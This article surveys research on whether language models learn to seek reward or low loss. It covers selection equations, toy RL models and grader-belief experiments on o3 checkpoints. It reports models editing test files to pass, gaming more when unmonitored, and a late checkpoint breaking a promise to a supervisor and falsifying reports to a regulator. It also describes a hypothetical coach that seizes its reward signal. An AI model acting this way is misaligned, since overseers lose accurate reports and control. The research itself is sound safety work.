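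A predictor can also produce self-fulfilling prophecies without any concept of itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* argues that this can happen if its model of the world includes a predictor whose forecasts always come true, and it keeps revising its account of the future until it is consistent. *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* warns that models trained to treat outcomes as given may still influence events to find a self-fulfilling forecast.

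### Hidden incentives to change the data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning algorithms exploit this kind of influence. They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve a learner's performance, and hidden if the learner nevertheless doesn't learn that behaviour.

In one test, a model repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the most accurate guess for each is zero. But if its guess for the first number is above 0.5, the second number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the first number raises its average squared error to about 1.25 but lets the model predict the second number perfectly from the next round on, so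 the total falls to about 1.25.

Ordinary gradient descent almost never found this trick, because each update depended only on the current errors. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained several models in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When the groups were large, the models often learned the trick, even though the loss function had not changed.

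Even so, these models were far too simple to want a low loss. Each was a pair of adjustable numbers, its two guesses, and the outer loop kept the pairs that scored well. The test shows that selection can produce steering in a system without a goal.

Language-model developers could accidentally create a slow outer loop if they repeatedly trained models on web text that earlier models had influenced and kept whichever line of models had the lowest loss. Comparing every model on the same text would remove most of the advantage a model gets from having made its own text easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues tried a similar remedy. They moved models between copies of the environment so that each model's improvements benefited another model, which greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests.

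The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news service, where showing people an article made them more interested in its topic. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At accuracies above 60%, it changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

Another of their tests shows the risk of inferring foresight from behaviour. A learner that counted only its current reward should have chosen a selfish action, which gave slightly more reward now but reduced the next round's reward by a larger amount. With Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, it kept choosing the cooperative action 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without an outer loop. The learner rarely changed its action, so cooperative rounds usually followed other cooperative rounds and benefited from them. It therefore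 overestimated the value of cooperating, and its behaviour looked like planning ahead.

### Training on the model's own text

A model's own output can also become training data. Suppose a model gives "heads" a probability of 60%, and developers train it to predict its own output. On average, this training leaves the probability unchanged, because 60% of the outputs are heads. Variety can still disappear by chance. A word with a 10% probability is missing from 35% of samples of ten words, and a model trained only on such a sample learns not to use it.

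If the model is instead trained by reinforcement learning with low loss as the reward, heads gets a reward of ln 0.6, or −0.51, and tails gets ln 0.4, or −0.92. Training makes heads more likely until the model writes nothing else and its loss is almost zero. These updates include the effect of the model's output on what it has to predict, which training on fixed text leaves out.

One image generator shows what such an effect can look like. It was trained to produce pictures that a second network would classify as real, and it always drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw convincingly, and the generator was scored only on the pictures it produced, so hiding the hands avoided the penalty for drawing them badly.

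Developers don't normally reward language models for predicting their own text, but some recent methods do something similar. *WMLLM* (2026) trains an agent that must predict the results of a proposed solution before trying it, and the prediction error is part of the learning signal. Such an agent might gain by proposing solutions whose results are easy to predict, although the reward for good solutions could outweigh that gain.

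Training on human feedback also seems to make a model's text more predictable. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that models trained this way mostly write a more predictable subset of what the original model would write, and that they produce stretches of text that can serve as a blueprint for a long reply. But they also become worse at predicting ordinary text, which would be strange if they were trying to lower their prediction loss. A simpler explanation is that raters prefer replies that stay on course, and a plan helps with that. Whether reinforcement learning makes models want the raters' approval is a separate question.

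### Christiano's five routes to a goal

Christiano once listed five ways in which a language model could come to behave in a goal-directed way:

1. It imitates an agent that has goals.
2. People use it to predict which actions would have led to a particular result.
3. It reasons in a goal-directed way in order to predict better, and this reasoning carries over to new situations unpredictably.
4. Developers use reinforcement learning to train it towards a goal.
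5. Another program uses it to predict the consequences of many actions, then chooses between them.

The first route could produce steering if the prompt were a story about an AI that wants text to be easy to predict, but the goal would belong to the character and would last only as long as the story.

Only the third route begins with prediction itself. A predictor has limited computing power, so it must choose what to work on and what to store for later. Christiano expected a sufficiently large model to make some of these choices by considering their consequences, because this should lower its loss. He had not seen a worrying example, and considered this route more speculative than the second, fourth and fifth. He also thought it would be the most worrying route if it happened, because a model with some other goal might keep predicting well just to pass its safety tests.

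Even then, the model doesn't necessarily want a low loss. Choosing what to store for later is a way of predicting the text in the prompt, much as the networks that von Oswald and colleagues studied fitted the examples in their prompts. The model would steer towards predictable text only if it also used such reasoning to choose what to write.

### Repetition as apparent evidence

Repetition is the behaviour that looks most like steering. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence, and the loss falls towards zero with each successive copy. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a case in Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial model at the time, though it describes such failures as uncommon.

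*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the more often a sentence has appeared, the more likely the model is to write it again. Suppose the chance of a repeat is 20% after one appearance, 60% after two and 90% after three, and no other sentence has a chance as high as 20%. A program that always takes the most probable continuation will repeat the sentence forever. A program that draws continuations at random, using the model's probabilities, will repeat it three times in a row in only 11% of cases. The model is the same in both cases, so the repetition is partly due to the program that turns its probabilities into text.

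It is still unclear why models give repetition such a high probability. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) attributes this to repetitive training text, and reports that a model no longer fell into endless loops when the researchers hid some of the repeated words from it during training.

Other researchers attribute repetition to induction heads, components of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current words and copy what followed. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), certain neurons then amplify the copying. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) identified patterns of internal activity responsible for repetition and reduced the repetition by switching them off.

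The two explanations may be compatible, since the amount of repetition in the training text affects whether induction heads form. Neither requires the model to want a low loss. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that researchers have lacked a comparison across many independently trained models.

Loops in reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, also look more like failures than a strategy. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open models on competition mathematics. All of them looped when they nearly always chose the most probable word, and making the choice more random removed most of the looping. Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family, and most models looped more on harder problems. Models trained to copy a teacher model looped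 far more than the teacher. If looping were a skill for lowering loss, more capable models should be better at it, although a weak model might have more to gain from easy text.

When a program draws each word at random from a language model's predictions, the text tends to become harder to predict as it gets longer. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) measured this as a rise in entropy, which is the model's expected loss on its own next word. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) attributes the rise to small errors that accumulate because the model is trained only on real text but has to continue its own imperfect text. Entropy should fall if a model steers towards text that is easy to predict, so the rise is the best available evidence against steering. The evidence is indirect, however, and the models in the 2019 paper may have been too weak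 to steer.

### What a direct test would involve

As of 2026, no published experiment appears to directly test whether a language model chooses words to make its later predictions easier. Researchers could test this by inventing a format in which the word "red" introduces a fixed phrase and "blue" introduces ten random digits. They would tell the model that both words are equally common, then let it continue the text. The fixed phrase would add almost nothing to the model's loss, while the digits would add 10 × ln 10, or about 23. A model that only predicts should give each word about 50% probability, while one that wanted a low total loss should favour "red".

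A model that favours "red" might simply prefer that word, so the researchers would also have to swap the meanings, making "blue" introduce the phrase, and check whether the preference moves to "blue". They could then tell the model that another program will choose the word, so that steering would have no benefit. The format must be new to the model, because gradient descent would already have corrected its probabilities in a familiar one.

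To steer, a model would need to identify in advance which passages will be easy for it to predict. Its output probabilities measure its uncertainty about the next word, but don't directly measure its uncertainty about a passage it has yet to write. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that what language models say about themselves is largely generic, so a model's statement that it wants a low loss, or doesn't, would be weak evidence about that model.

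## When reinforcement learning favours reasoning about reward

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, and features shared by the high-scoring attempts tend to become more common. If those attempts often contain reasoning about the grader, that reasoning can become more common too. The argument from generality gives one reason to expect this, since aiming to score well is useful on every task, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is or what could cancel it. Since late 2025, researchers have proposed theoretical models in which the effect depends on a few quantities that experimenters could in principle measure.

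### The selection equation

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a language model's possible outputs like a population of animals. A trait is any property that a researcher can score for each output. For example, the score s could be 1 if an answer discusses the grader and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's level, T, is the average score, weighted by how likely the model is to produce each output.

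An update multiplies the probability of each output by some factor ω. These factors average exactly 1, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 both before and after. If the scores themselves stay the same, the new level is the average of ω × s, so the change in the level is

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

where E is the average over what the model wrote before the update. The covariance is positive if the update favours outputs with the trait.

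Suppose 20% of a model's outputs discuss the grader, and an update makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. Their share rises to 30%. The share of other outputs falls from 80% to 70%, so each is 0.875 times as likely as before. The average of ωs is 0.30 and the old share was 0.20, so the covariance of ω and s is 0.10.

The full equation has another term for changes in the scores:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

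The covariance is the selection term and E[ωΔs] is the transmission term. Transmission is zero for a trait that is visible in the output, such as discussing the grader, because the same text has that trait whichever version of the model writes it. Transmission can be nonzero for an internal trait, because a model could come to write the same programs for a different reason. Suppose an update leaves the probability of every output unchanged, but the model now represents the grader while writing 25% of them instead of 20%. The selection term is zero, and transmission accounts for the whole increase of 0.05.

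This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. It holds for any training method because its derivation uses only the definition of an average. For the same reason, it can't forecast anything by itself. Using it requires ω, which is known only after the update. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a form of accounting.

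### Traits that nobody asked for

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a "hitchhiker" if selection spreads or suppresses it even though the reward function does not explicitly target it. They compare hitchhikers to the floppy ears and spotted coats that appeared within a few generations in silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness.

The researchers first checked the idea on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward. They made the trait more common or less common among high-quality answers, but the trait itself never affected the reward. Training made the trait spread when high-quality answers were more likely to have it and shrink when they were less likely to, but it could not change how common the trait was if no answer displayed it.

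The main experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion weights. The researchers gave it multiple-choice arithmetic problems such as (36 + 22) × 6, and added a line in which another person suggested one of the four options. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. In different runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control run had no suggestions.

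To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked 512 further questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. If a model picks a wrong option 60% of the time when the user suggests it, but only 5% of the time when the user suggests another wrong option, the suggestion accounts for 55 percentage points. By the end of training, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. In the 10%, 25% and control runs, suggestions made almost no difference. For each condition, the Price equation's total was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the suggestion fully determines the answer.

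The dividing line is about where one would expect. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. It gains nothing by following suggestions that are also right 25% of the time, but it doubles its score if they are right half the time.

"Hitchhiking" is a slightly misleading name for this result, because following the suggestions was a good way for a weak model to get the sums right, whereas floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tamer. Reasoning about the grader could spread because it helps the model score well, or merely because it accompanies whatever does, like the second signal in the example of Turner's robot, which gained influence without contributing to the action.

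The team also tracked 15 internal features of a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. Features initially associated with high reward generally became more active, and those associated with low reward became less active, though both mostly levelled off within five updates. The equation's estimated change for each update had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured change.

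The researchers kept the transmission term at zero by training only the layers after the one they measured. In ordinary training, every layer can change. A developer who tracked a feature for "thinking about the grader" in the same way would miss this thinking if the model started to represent the grader by a different pattern of activity.

### The informal version

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research had set out much the same idea in words in 2025, as the behavioural selection model. It predicts which patterns of thought a trained model will have from how far each pattern leads to behaviour that causes training to select that pattern, and from the prior, which is how likely the pattern was to begin with.

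They use "motivation" very broadly. It can include "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket", and calling a pattern a motivation is only a way of predicting what the network will do. This is wanting in the behavioural sense described earlier. Even if the prediction that training will favour a reward-seeking motivation is correct, someone still has to check whether the network represents a grader.

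Redwood Research notes that policy-gradient training resembles Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. The resemblance is imperfect because Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by the same factor however unlikely the hypothesis was, whereas in training a rare pattern appears in few attempts and so gets little reinforcement.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this explicit for GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares attempts at the same prompt. In each batch, a behaviour gains

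Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and Ā is how far above average those attempts score, in standard deviations. The constant κη depends on the training recipe, and θ is the logarithm of the behaviour's weight in the policy. If a behaviour appears in 1% of attempts and Ā is 1, θ increases by 0.01κη. If it appears in half of attempts and Ā is only 0.1, θ increases by 0.05κη, five times as much.

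Unlike the Price equation, this formula can produce forecasts. Beam's developers measured how common various behaviours were before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favoured them. Across 318 training runs, the two measurements together predicted gains in reward better than how common the behaviours were alone. This is encouraging for the general approach, but it concerns one training recipe and doesn't show that the formula would work for reward-seeking.

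### A race between reward-seeking and local skill

*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, applies this kind of reasoning to reward-seeking. In its toy model, some attempts include reasoning about how to get reward, and the rest rely on "local" skill, such as habits that suit one kind of task.

In each training environment, the model makes some attempts by seeking reward and the rest by using skills local to that environment. The share of reward-seeking attempts grows in environments where they score better on average. Both approaches also improve with practice, in proportion to how often the model uses them, and both can eventually reach a perfect score. Once they score equally well, training no longer favours either. The outcome therefore depends on whether reward-seeking becomes the main approach before the local skills score just as well.

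With a single environment, reinforcement learning can favour reward-seeking because it scores better at the start and local skill improves too slowly to catch up. Reward-seeking can also prevail without an initial advantage if it improves much faster. Training on many environments can also favour reward-seeking because it transfers between them. A model that learns to reason about what the grader rewards in one coding task may do the same in the next, while a trick for one programming library is useless in tasks that don't use that library.

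A stripped-down version shows how much transfer can matter. In the earlier policy with one weight, the weight w was the logarithm of the odds of choosing reply A. With a step size of 1, the average update moves such a weight by

p(1 − p) × (difference in average reward)

where p is the probability of the choice. Let p be the share of attempts that reason about reward, and suppose it starts at 1%. Those attempts score 0.2 more than the others, but local skill keeps improving, so the gap shrinks by 1% of its size with every update. With one environment, the share has reached only 1.2% by the time the gap has closed.

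Now suppose the model trains on several such environments at once. Suppose also that when an update changes reward-seeking in one environment, it changes it a tenth as much in each of the others, while local skills do not transfer.

| Number of environments | Final share of reward-seeking attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 30 | 4% |
| 50 | 86% |
| 100 | 99% |

The jump is abrupt because a pattern that becomes more common also gets more reinforcement. Enough variety in the environments can make up for a very low starting probability. If reward-seeking starts at 1%, it ends up in half of all attempts with about 45 environments. Starting at 0.1%, it needs about 500, and at 0.01%, about 5,000. *Physics of RL* reports a similar trade-off for the full model, where plotting the number of environments needed against the starting probability on logarithmic scales gives roughly a straight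 line.

This depends heavily on what transfers. If local skills in the stripped-down version transferred as well as reward-seeking does, the gap would close faster by the same factor, and adding environments would make no difference. The essay also reports simulations of environments that differed in how fast the model learned and how similar they were to one another. Reward-seeking could also improve with practice in these simulations, and more variety favoured it as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skill.

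### What the toy model leaves out

The author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic. The model sorts attempts into only two kinds, represents reward-seeking by a single number, and adds up the transfer from different environments as if each contribution were independent. It also assumes that when the AI being trained gets better at a task without thinking about reward, it gets no better at the task when it does think about reward.

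That last assumption is the hardest to accept, since it means a model would have to learn programming twice. The author suggests that reward-seeking would be easier to reach if local skill improved reward-seeking attempts but those attempts didn't improve local skill. One reader concluded nearly the opposite. If reward-seeking merely draws on skills the model has to learn for each environment anyway, it may not be worth learning, and training might do better to develop those skills further.

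The same reader pointed out that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, helps in many environments. So it is easier to believe that varied training favours general patterns than that it favours reward-seeking in particular.

Another commenter objected that the essay conflates two questions: whether the model plans ahead, and whether it treats its own grading as something it could change. All four combinations of answers are possible. The commenter's example was an AI health coach that gets its reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

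| | Treats the grading as something it can change | Treats the grading as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Behaves well until it can seize control of its reward signal | Behaves well until it can force the user to exercise |
| Does not plan ahead | Alters the signal by chance, and reinforcement turns this into a habit | Pressures the user by chance, and reinforcement turns this into a habit |

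The author explained that the essay only contrasts thinking about the grading process, and optimising for it, with taking actions that happen to score well, without judging whether the result is good or bad. A reward-seeker might behave well in a new situation if it reasoned about what a good grader would want there.

Still, the objection is right that the toy model has a limit. A coaching model that planned to force its user to exercise might think only about heart rates and steps, never about its grader. The toy model would count the coach's attempts as local skill, so a low share of reward-seeking would not be evidence that the coach was safe.

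Experiments are needed to show whether any of the essay's quantities describe real training. The author thinks it would be hopeless to start with existing training runs, because too much happens in them at once, and proposes small experiments instead. Researchers would first fine-tune a language model so that it reasons about reward fairly often and this reasoning helps by a known amount. They would then train it on one environment at a time and measure how far each skill carries over to the other environments. Finally, they would train it on several environments together to see whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting share.

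### Varied training on a fixed budget

The comparison in the table above is not quite fair, because a model that trains on 100 environments in parallel also gets 100 times as much training. In practice, a developer has limited computing power and has to decide how to divide it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research published the paper on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They report that they verified the framework empirically in several reinforcement learning pipelines. One of its predictions is that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

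The stripped-down version behaves the same way. Suppose a developer has 10,000 updates to divide among environments. With 10 environments, local skill catches up in all of them and reward-seeking's share ends at 1.6%. With 100, each environment gets only 100 updates, and more than a third of the original gap remains at the end. Meanwhile, reward-seeking has gained a little from every update in every other environment, and its share reaches 96%.

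Variety in training removes habits that work only by coincidence, such as the CoinRun agent's habit of running right. If the prediction is correct, variety may also favour the aim of pleasing whoever is grading, which is awkward for developers.

Apollo Research hopes that measuring these pressures will give the field a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been qualitative. Its co-authors at other organisations do not necessarily share its wider views on how much this research could reduce AI risk.

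### How common the thought is before training

All these models take the starting probability as an input rather than predicting it. The starting probability matters even more in practice than in the smooth calculations above, where a pattern with a share of 0.01% begins to grow at the first update. Real training programs sample a limited number of attempts and can only reinforce patterns that appear in them.

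*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies this in a small artificial world, where an agent has to learn to switch to a new action after its own failures. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that contained a success with the new action. Below a threshold, the agent kept its old preference, while above it the agent discovered the new action and used it generally. Near the threshold, the result depended on chance, so a single run could mislead in either direction.

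If one attempt in 10,000 reasons about the grader, and half of those succeed, a group of eight attempts has about a 0.04% chance of containing such a success. A training run with 1,000 groups would produce 0.4 such successes on average, and a run with 100,000 groups would produce 40. The same model, trained on the same reward, could therefore become a reward-seeker in the longer training run but not in the shorter one. The researchers have not yet confirmed the threshold in a real language model. They did a preliminary test of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, but it did not play whole games reliably enough to be trained this way.

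The starting mix of motives also matters when the motives earn the same reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, published in July 2026, considers a model with two equally good ways of completing a task. Suppose it uses one 20% of the time and the other 10%, and otherwise fails. Success earns 1 and failure 0, so the average reward is 0.3 and both ways earn 0.7 more than average. But the update to each way's logit is also proportional to how often the model uses it. With a step size of 1, the more common way's logit rises by 0.14 and the other's by 0.07. The more common way goes from twice as likely as the other to 2.15 times as likely, and its lead keeps growing.

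Geodesic applies this to two motives, one aligned and one misaligned, that produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. Whichever motive is more common at the start comes to dominate. All the runs look identical in training, but only those that began with mostly aligned motives behave well in new situations.

A good start offers less protection if cheating scores better. In another of Geodesic's cases, the model can solve 80% of tasks honestly, while a hack always works. If both are equally likely at first, training leads to the hack. If the hack is rare enough, the model first learns to do the tasks honestly, but the hack still has an advantage of 0.2 and eventually takes over. By the formula used above, the push towards the hack is about 0.002 when it makes up 1% of attempts, compared with 0.05 when it makes up half. A low starting probability therefore delays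 the hack, and whether the delay is long enough depends on when the developers stop training. The delay is also less reliable when attempts are sampled, because a few chance hacks early in a run can start the process sooner. Geodesic notes that toy models don't prove that any of this happens in language models.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concludes that developers should try to influence which motives a model acts on early in training, because a reward function can evaluate only the motives that the model tries. Developers do not yet know how to do this reliably. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, gives the example of inoculation prompting, which is meant to make training strengthen obedience instead of reward-seeking, but might still strengthen reward-seeking in the kind of environment where the model learned it.

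Removing knowledge from a model is another option, but its effects are uncertain. Removing knowledge of a particular training environment makes the model less likely to look for a score there and less able to find one. Puria would probably support that, but is wary of removing general knowledge about graders. Current models may take instructions more literally when they think an automatic grader is judging them than when they think a person is. A model with only a vague idea of automatic graders might stop distinguishing the two and take instructions just as literally when a person is judging. Puria offers this as one possibility among several, to show how easily a change could backfire.

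### Whether thinking about the grader helps

The other missing quantity is the size of the advantage. It could be zero where the task description is clear and the grader accurate. It could be negative where developers penalise long answers, since reasoning about the grader adds length. *Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking is always a good strategy in training, provided that the model is intelligent enough, it can work out the reward, and there is no penalty of this sort.

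The advantage should be larger where the description leaves out something the grader checks, or where the grader makes the predictable mistakes Christiano expected. A commenter on *Physics of RL* added that thinking about reward might lead a model to try effective strategies it would otherwise miss. But the commenter thought it quite plausible that narrower motives would do this better, because someone who cares about clean code notices different things from someone who cares about marks.

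So there is no reason to expect every training run to have the same result. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for the same effect in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. Differences in the starting probability, the variety of tasks or the quality of the graders could each explain the different results, but nobody has measured all three in both models.

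## What experiments show about reward-seeking in current models

A coding agent that passes its tests by copying the expected answers into its code may have learned a trick, misunderstood the task or wanted the grader's approval. The program and the score are the same in each case, so neither shows which explanation is right. A high score alone is even weaker evidence of the agent's motive, because programs that solve the task properly also get high scores.

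The agent's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner lists four explanations for a model that writes something like "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating text in which AI systems talk about reward. It may want reward as a means to something else. Or it may value reward for its own sake, the only one of the four that Turner argued against in his 2022 essay.

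Models also tend to describe their shortcuts as ordinary work. According to MIRI's survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Thaman found an explicit written rationale in 72% of the gaming episodes in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* and took this as a sign that models often see their exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model chooses its behaviour according to what it thinks the grader rewards, changing that belief should change the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI based their measurement on this idea.

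The simplest way to change a model's belief about what the grader prefers is to state the preference in the prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. When the team tried this, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user would like.

So the team used synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where some claim is true. The researchers then train the model they are studying to predict this text, and it tends to absorb the claim as background knowledge. The measurement has four steps:

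1. Choose a feature of code with two acceptable options. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list in one line, called a comprehension, or with a loop that adds items one at a time.
2. Choose a party to set against the grader. The team used the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU law that they expected to matter little.
3. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and the other party prefers loops. Train a second copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round.
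4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

About 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, describe each party's preference. None of them shows an AI system acting on that preference, because the model might then simply imitate that system.

The grader and the users must disagree because a model can infer one's preferences from the other's. If the documents mentioned only a grader that rewards comprehensions, a model that cared about users might infer that users like comprehensions too, and then behave exactly like a reward-seeker.

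| What guides the model | Only the grader appears, and it rewards comprehensions | Grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's approval | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | Loops |
| Users' wishes | Comprehensions, if it infers that users agree | Loops | Comprehensions |
| Habit | Its usual style | Its usual style | Its usual style |

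The team had this problem in their early experiments, which used one party at a time. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions.

The final measure compares the two copies:

gap = logit R(grader wants f, other party doesn't) − logit R(other party wants f, grader doesn't)

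Here R is the share of answers with feature f, and logit R is the logarithm of the odds, ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means the model's answers favour the grader's preferences, and a gap of zero means swapping the preferences made no difference.

The logarithm matters when a model nearly always writes in one style. A rise in comprehensions from 50% to 80% is 30 percentage points and gives a gap of 1.39. A rise from 95% to 99% is only 4 points but gives a larger gap, 1.65, because the odds increase more than fivefold. The odds would be infinite if every answer had the feature, so the team adds one imaginary answer with the feature and one without before calculating R.

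### Testing the method on models with known loyalties

A measurement like this could suggest that a model wants to please the grader even when it doesn't, for instance because the documents about graders are more memorable. To check for this, Højmark and colleagues made three models with known loyalties from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One was meant to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership.

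The researchers first placed the original model in a workspace full of conflicting preferences and instructed it to serve one party. They kept the attempts in which it did so and had the model rewrite its reasoning to omit the instruction and treat pleasing that party as the model's own goal. They then trained a model on the results.

On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which party each of the three models favoured. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, swapping their preferences changed the grader-pleasing model's rate of using comprehensions by 81 percentage points.

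The method did less well with the model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader against users on three other sets of coding tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model, since gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the user-pleasing training had the weakest effect. That is plausible, but they offered this explanation only after the check had failed. The failure is less of a problem for the main results, which compare two versions of a model, because even this model sided with users more than the original did.

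### Four stages of o3

The team applied the method to four saved stages, or checkpoints, of the reinforcement learning run that taught OpenAI's o3 to solve problems. These checkpoints had no safety training, so they are not the model OpenAI released. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of parties and two directions.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from early to late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints were simply better at learning from documents, since that should have widened every gap. The gap clearly grew on short Python problems, but results were mixed on two other sets of tasks, and the researchers don't know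 why.

The team also tested honesty, because coding style is a matter of taste. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
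|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

When the early checkpoint believed that the grader rewards completion, its odds of breaking its promise roughly doubled. The late checkpoint's odds rose by a factor of nearly 70. A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern, and one committed to honesty would have kept its promise in both cases. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

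Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke promises at a rate close to 87%, so the documents did not teach it to do so. It mostly stopped when it believed that the grader valued honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both discuss honesty at length.

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a clear example, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't complete the task, but reasoned that the grader runs tests and the tests would fail. It then made the promise and broke it, calling this deception in its reasoning.

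Even without any training on documents, the early and late checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at a grader in 39–42%, in tests designed to elicit this behaviour. When asked for a random odd number, the late checkpoint answered 4 after identifying stray text that described a grader rewarding even numbers.

### Models that learned to edit their tests

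Redwood Research supplied two more models that reinforcement learning on coding tasks had taught to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this kind of gaming from reward-seeking, since a model could learn to skip difficult tests without thinking about a grader. If these two models had learned only to game tests, documents about loops and comprehensions should have affected them no more than they affected the original models.

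On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style (loops or comprehensions) rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in the other model, Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had independently noticed that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b, and that this model reasoned about reward more openly.

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the gpt-oss-120b result is good evidence that learning to game one kind of grader can make a model more responsive to graders in general. The Kimi K2.5 result is in the same direction but much weaker. Most of the gaps on other tasks also grew, though Kimi K2.5's gap on the promise-breaking task did not.

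### Other explanations for the gap

A model could follow the grader because it believes the grader is a good judge of code. One of the synthetic documents describes graders that treat comprehensions as a strong sign of expertise in Python. A model that only wanted to write good code might use such a grader's preferences as evidence of what good code is. Reinforcement learning could strengthen this habit, because grades in training usually indicate whether code works.

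The honesty results are harder to explain this way, because a model can recognise that breaking a promise is dishonest without a grader. But it might still treat the grader as the best guide to its task, so Turner's distinction between wanting reward and misunderstanding the task applies here too.

The method also can't show whether the late checkpoint was a terminal or an instrumental reward-seeker, because Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both. And it can't distinguish reward-seeking from the other motives that Redwood Research calls fitness-seeking, such as wanting to be deployed.

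Varying the oversight can help reveal reward-seeking. *Propensities Please* (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents and gave it coding tasks with a cue about whether anyone was monitoring it. On one set of tasks, the training raised the model's rate of gaming from 16% to 58% in the unmonitored version, but the model never gamed the monitored version in 100 attempts. On another set, the rate rose from 39% to 100% without monitoring and from 3% to 32% with it.

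This model took monitoring into account, which a fixed habit of gaming would not explain. It could have been avoiding punishment so that it could pursue another aim, or it could have wanted the highest score and expected a monitor to deduct points for cheating. To tell these motives apart, an experimenter would have to vary what the monitor can do to the model, as well as whether it is there.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether synthetic documents could stop a model that learns to game its reward from becoming misaligned more broadly. The model expressed the beliefs from the documents when questioned, but they did not prevent the misalignment. The study was small, with only four or five training runs per condition, but it shows that a model can state a belief without the belief having the expected effect on what it learns.

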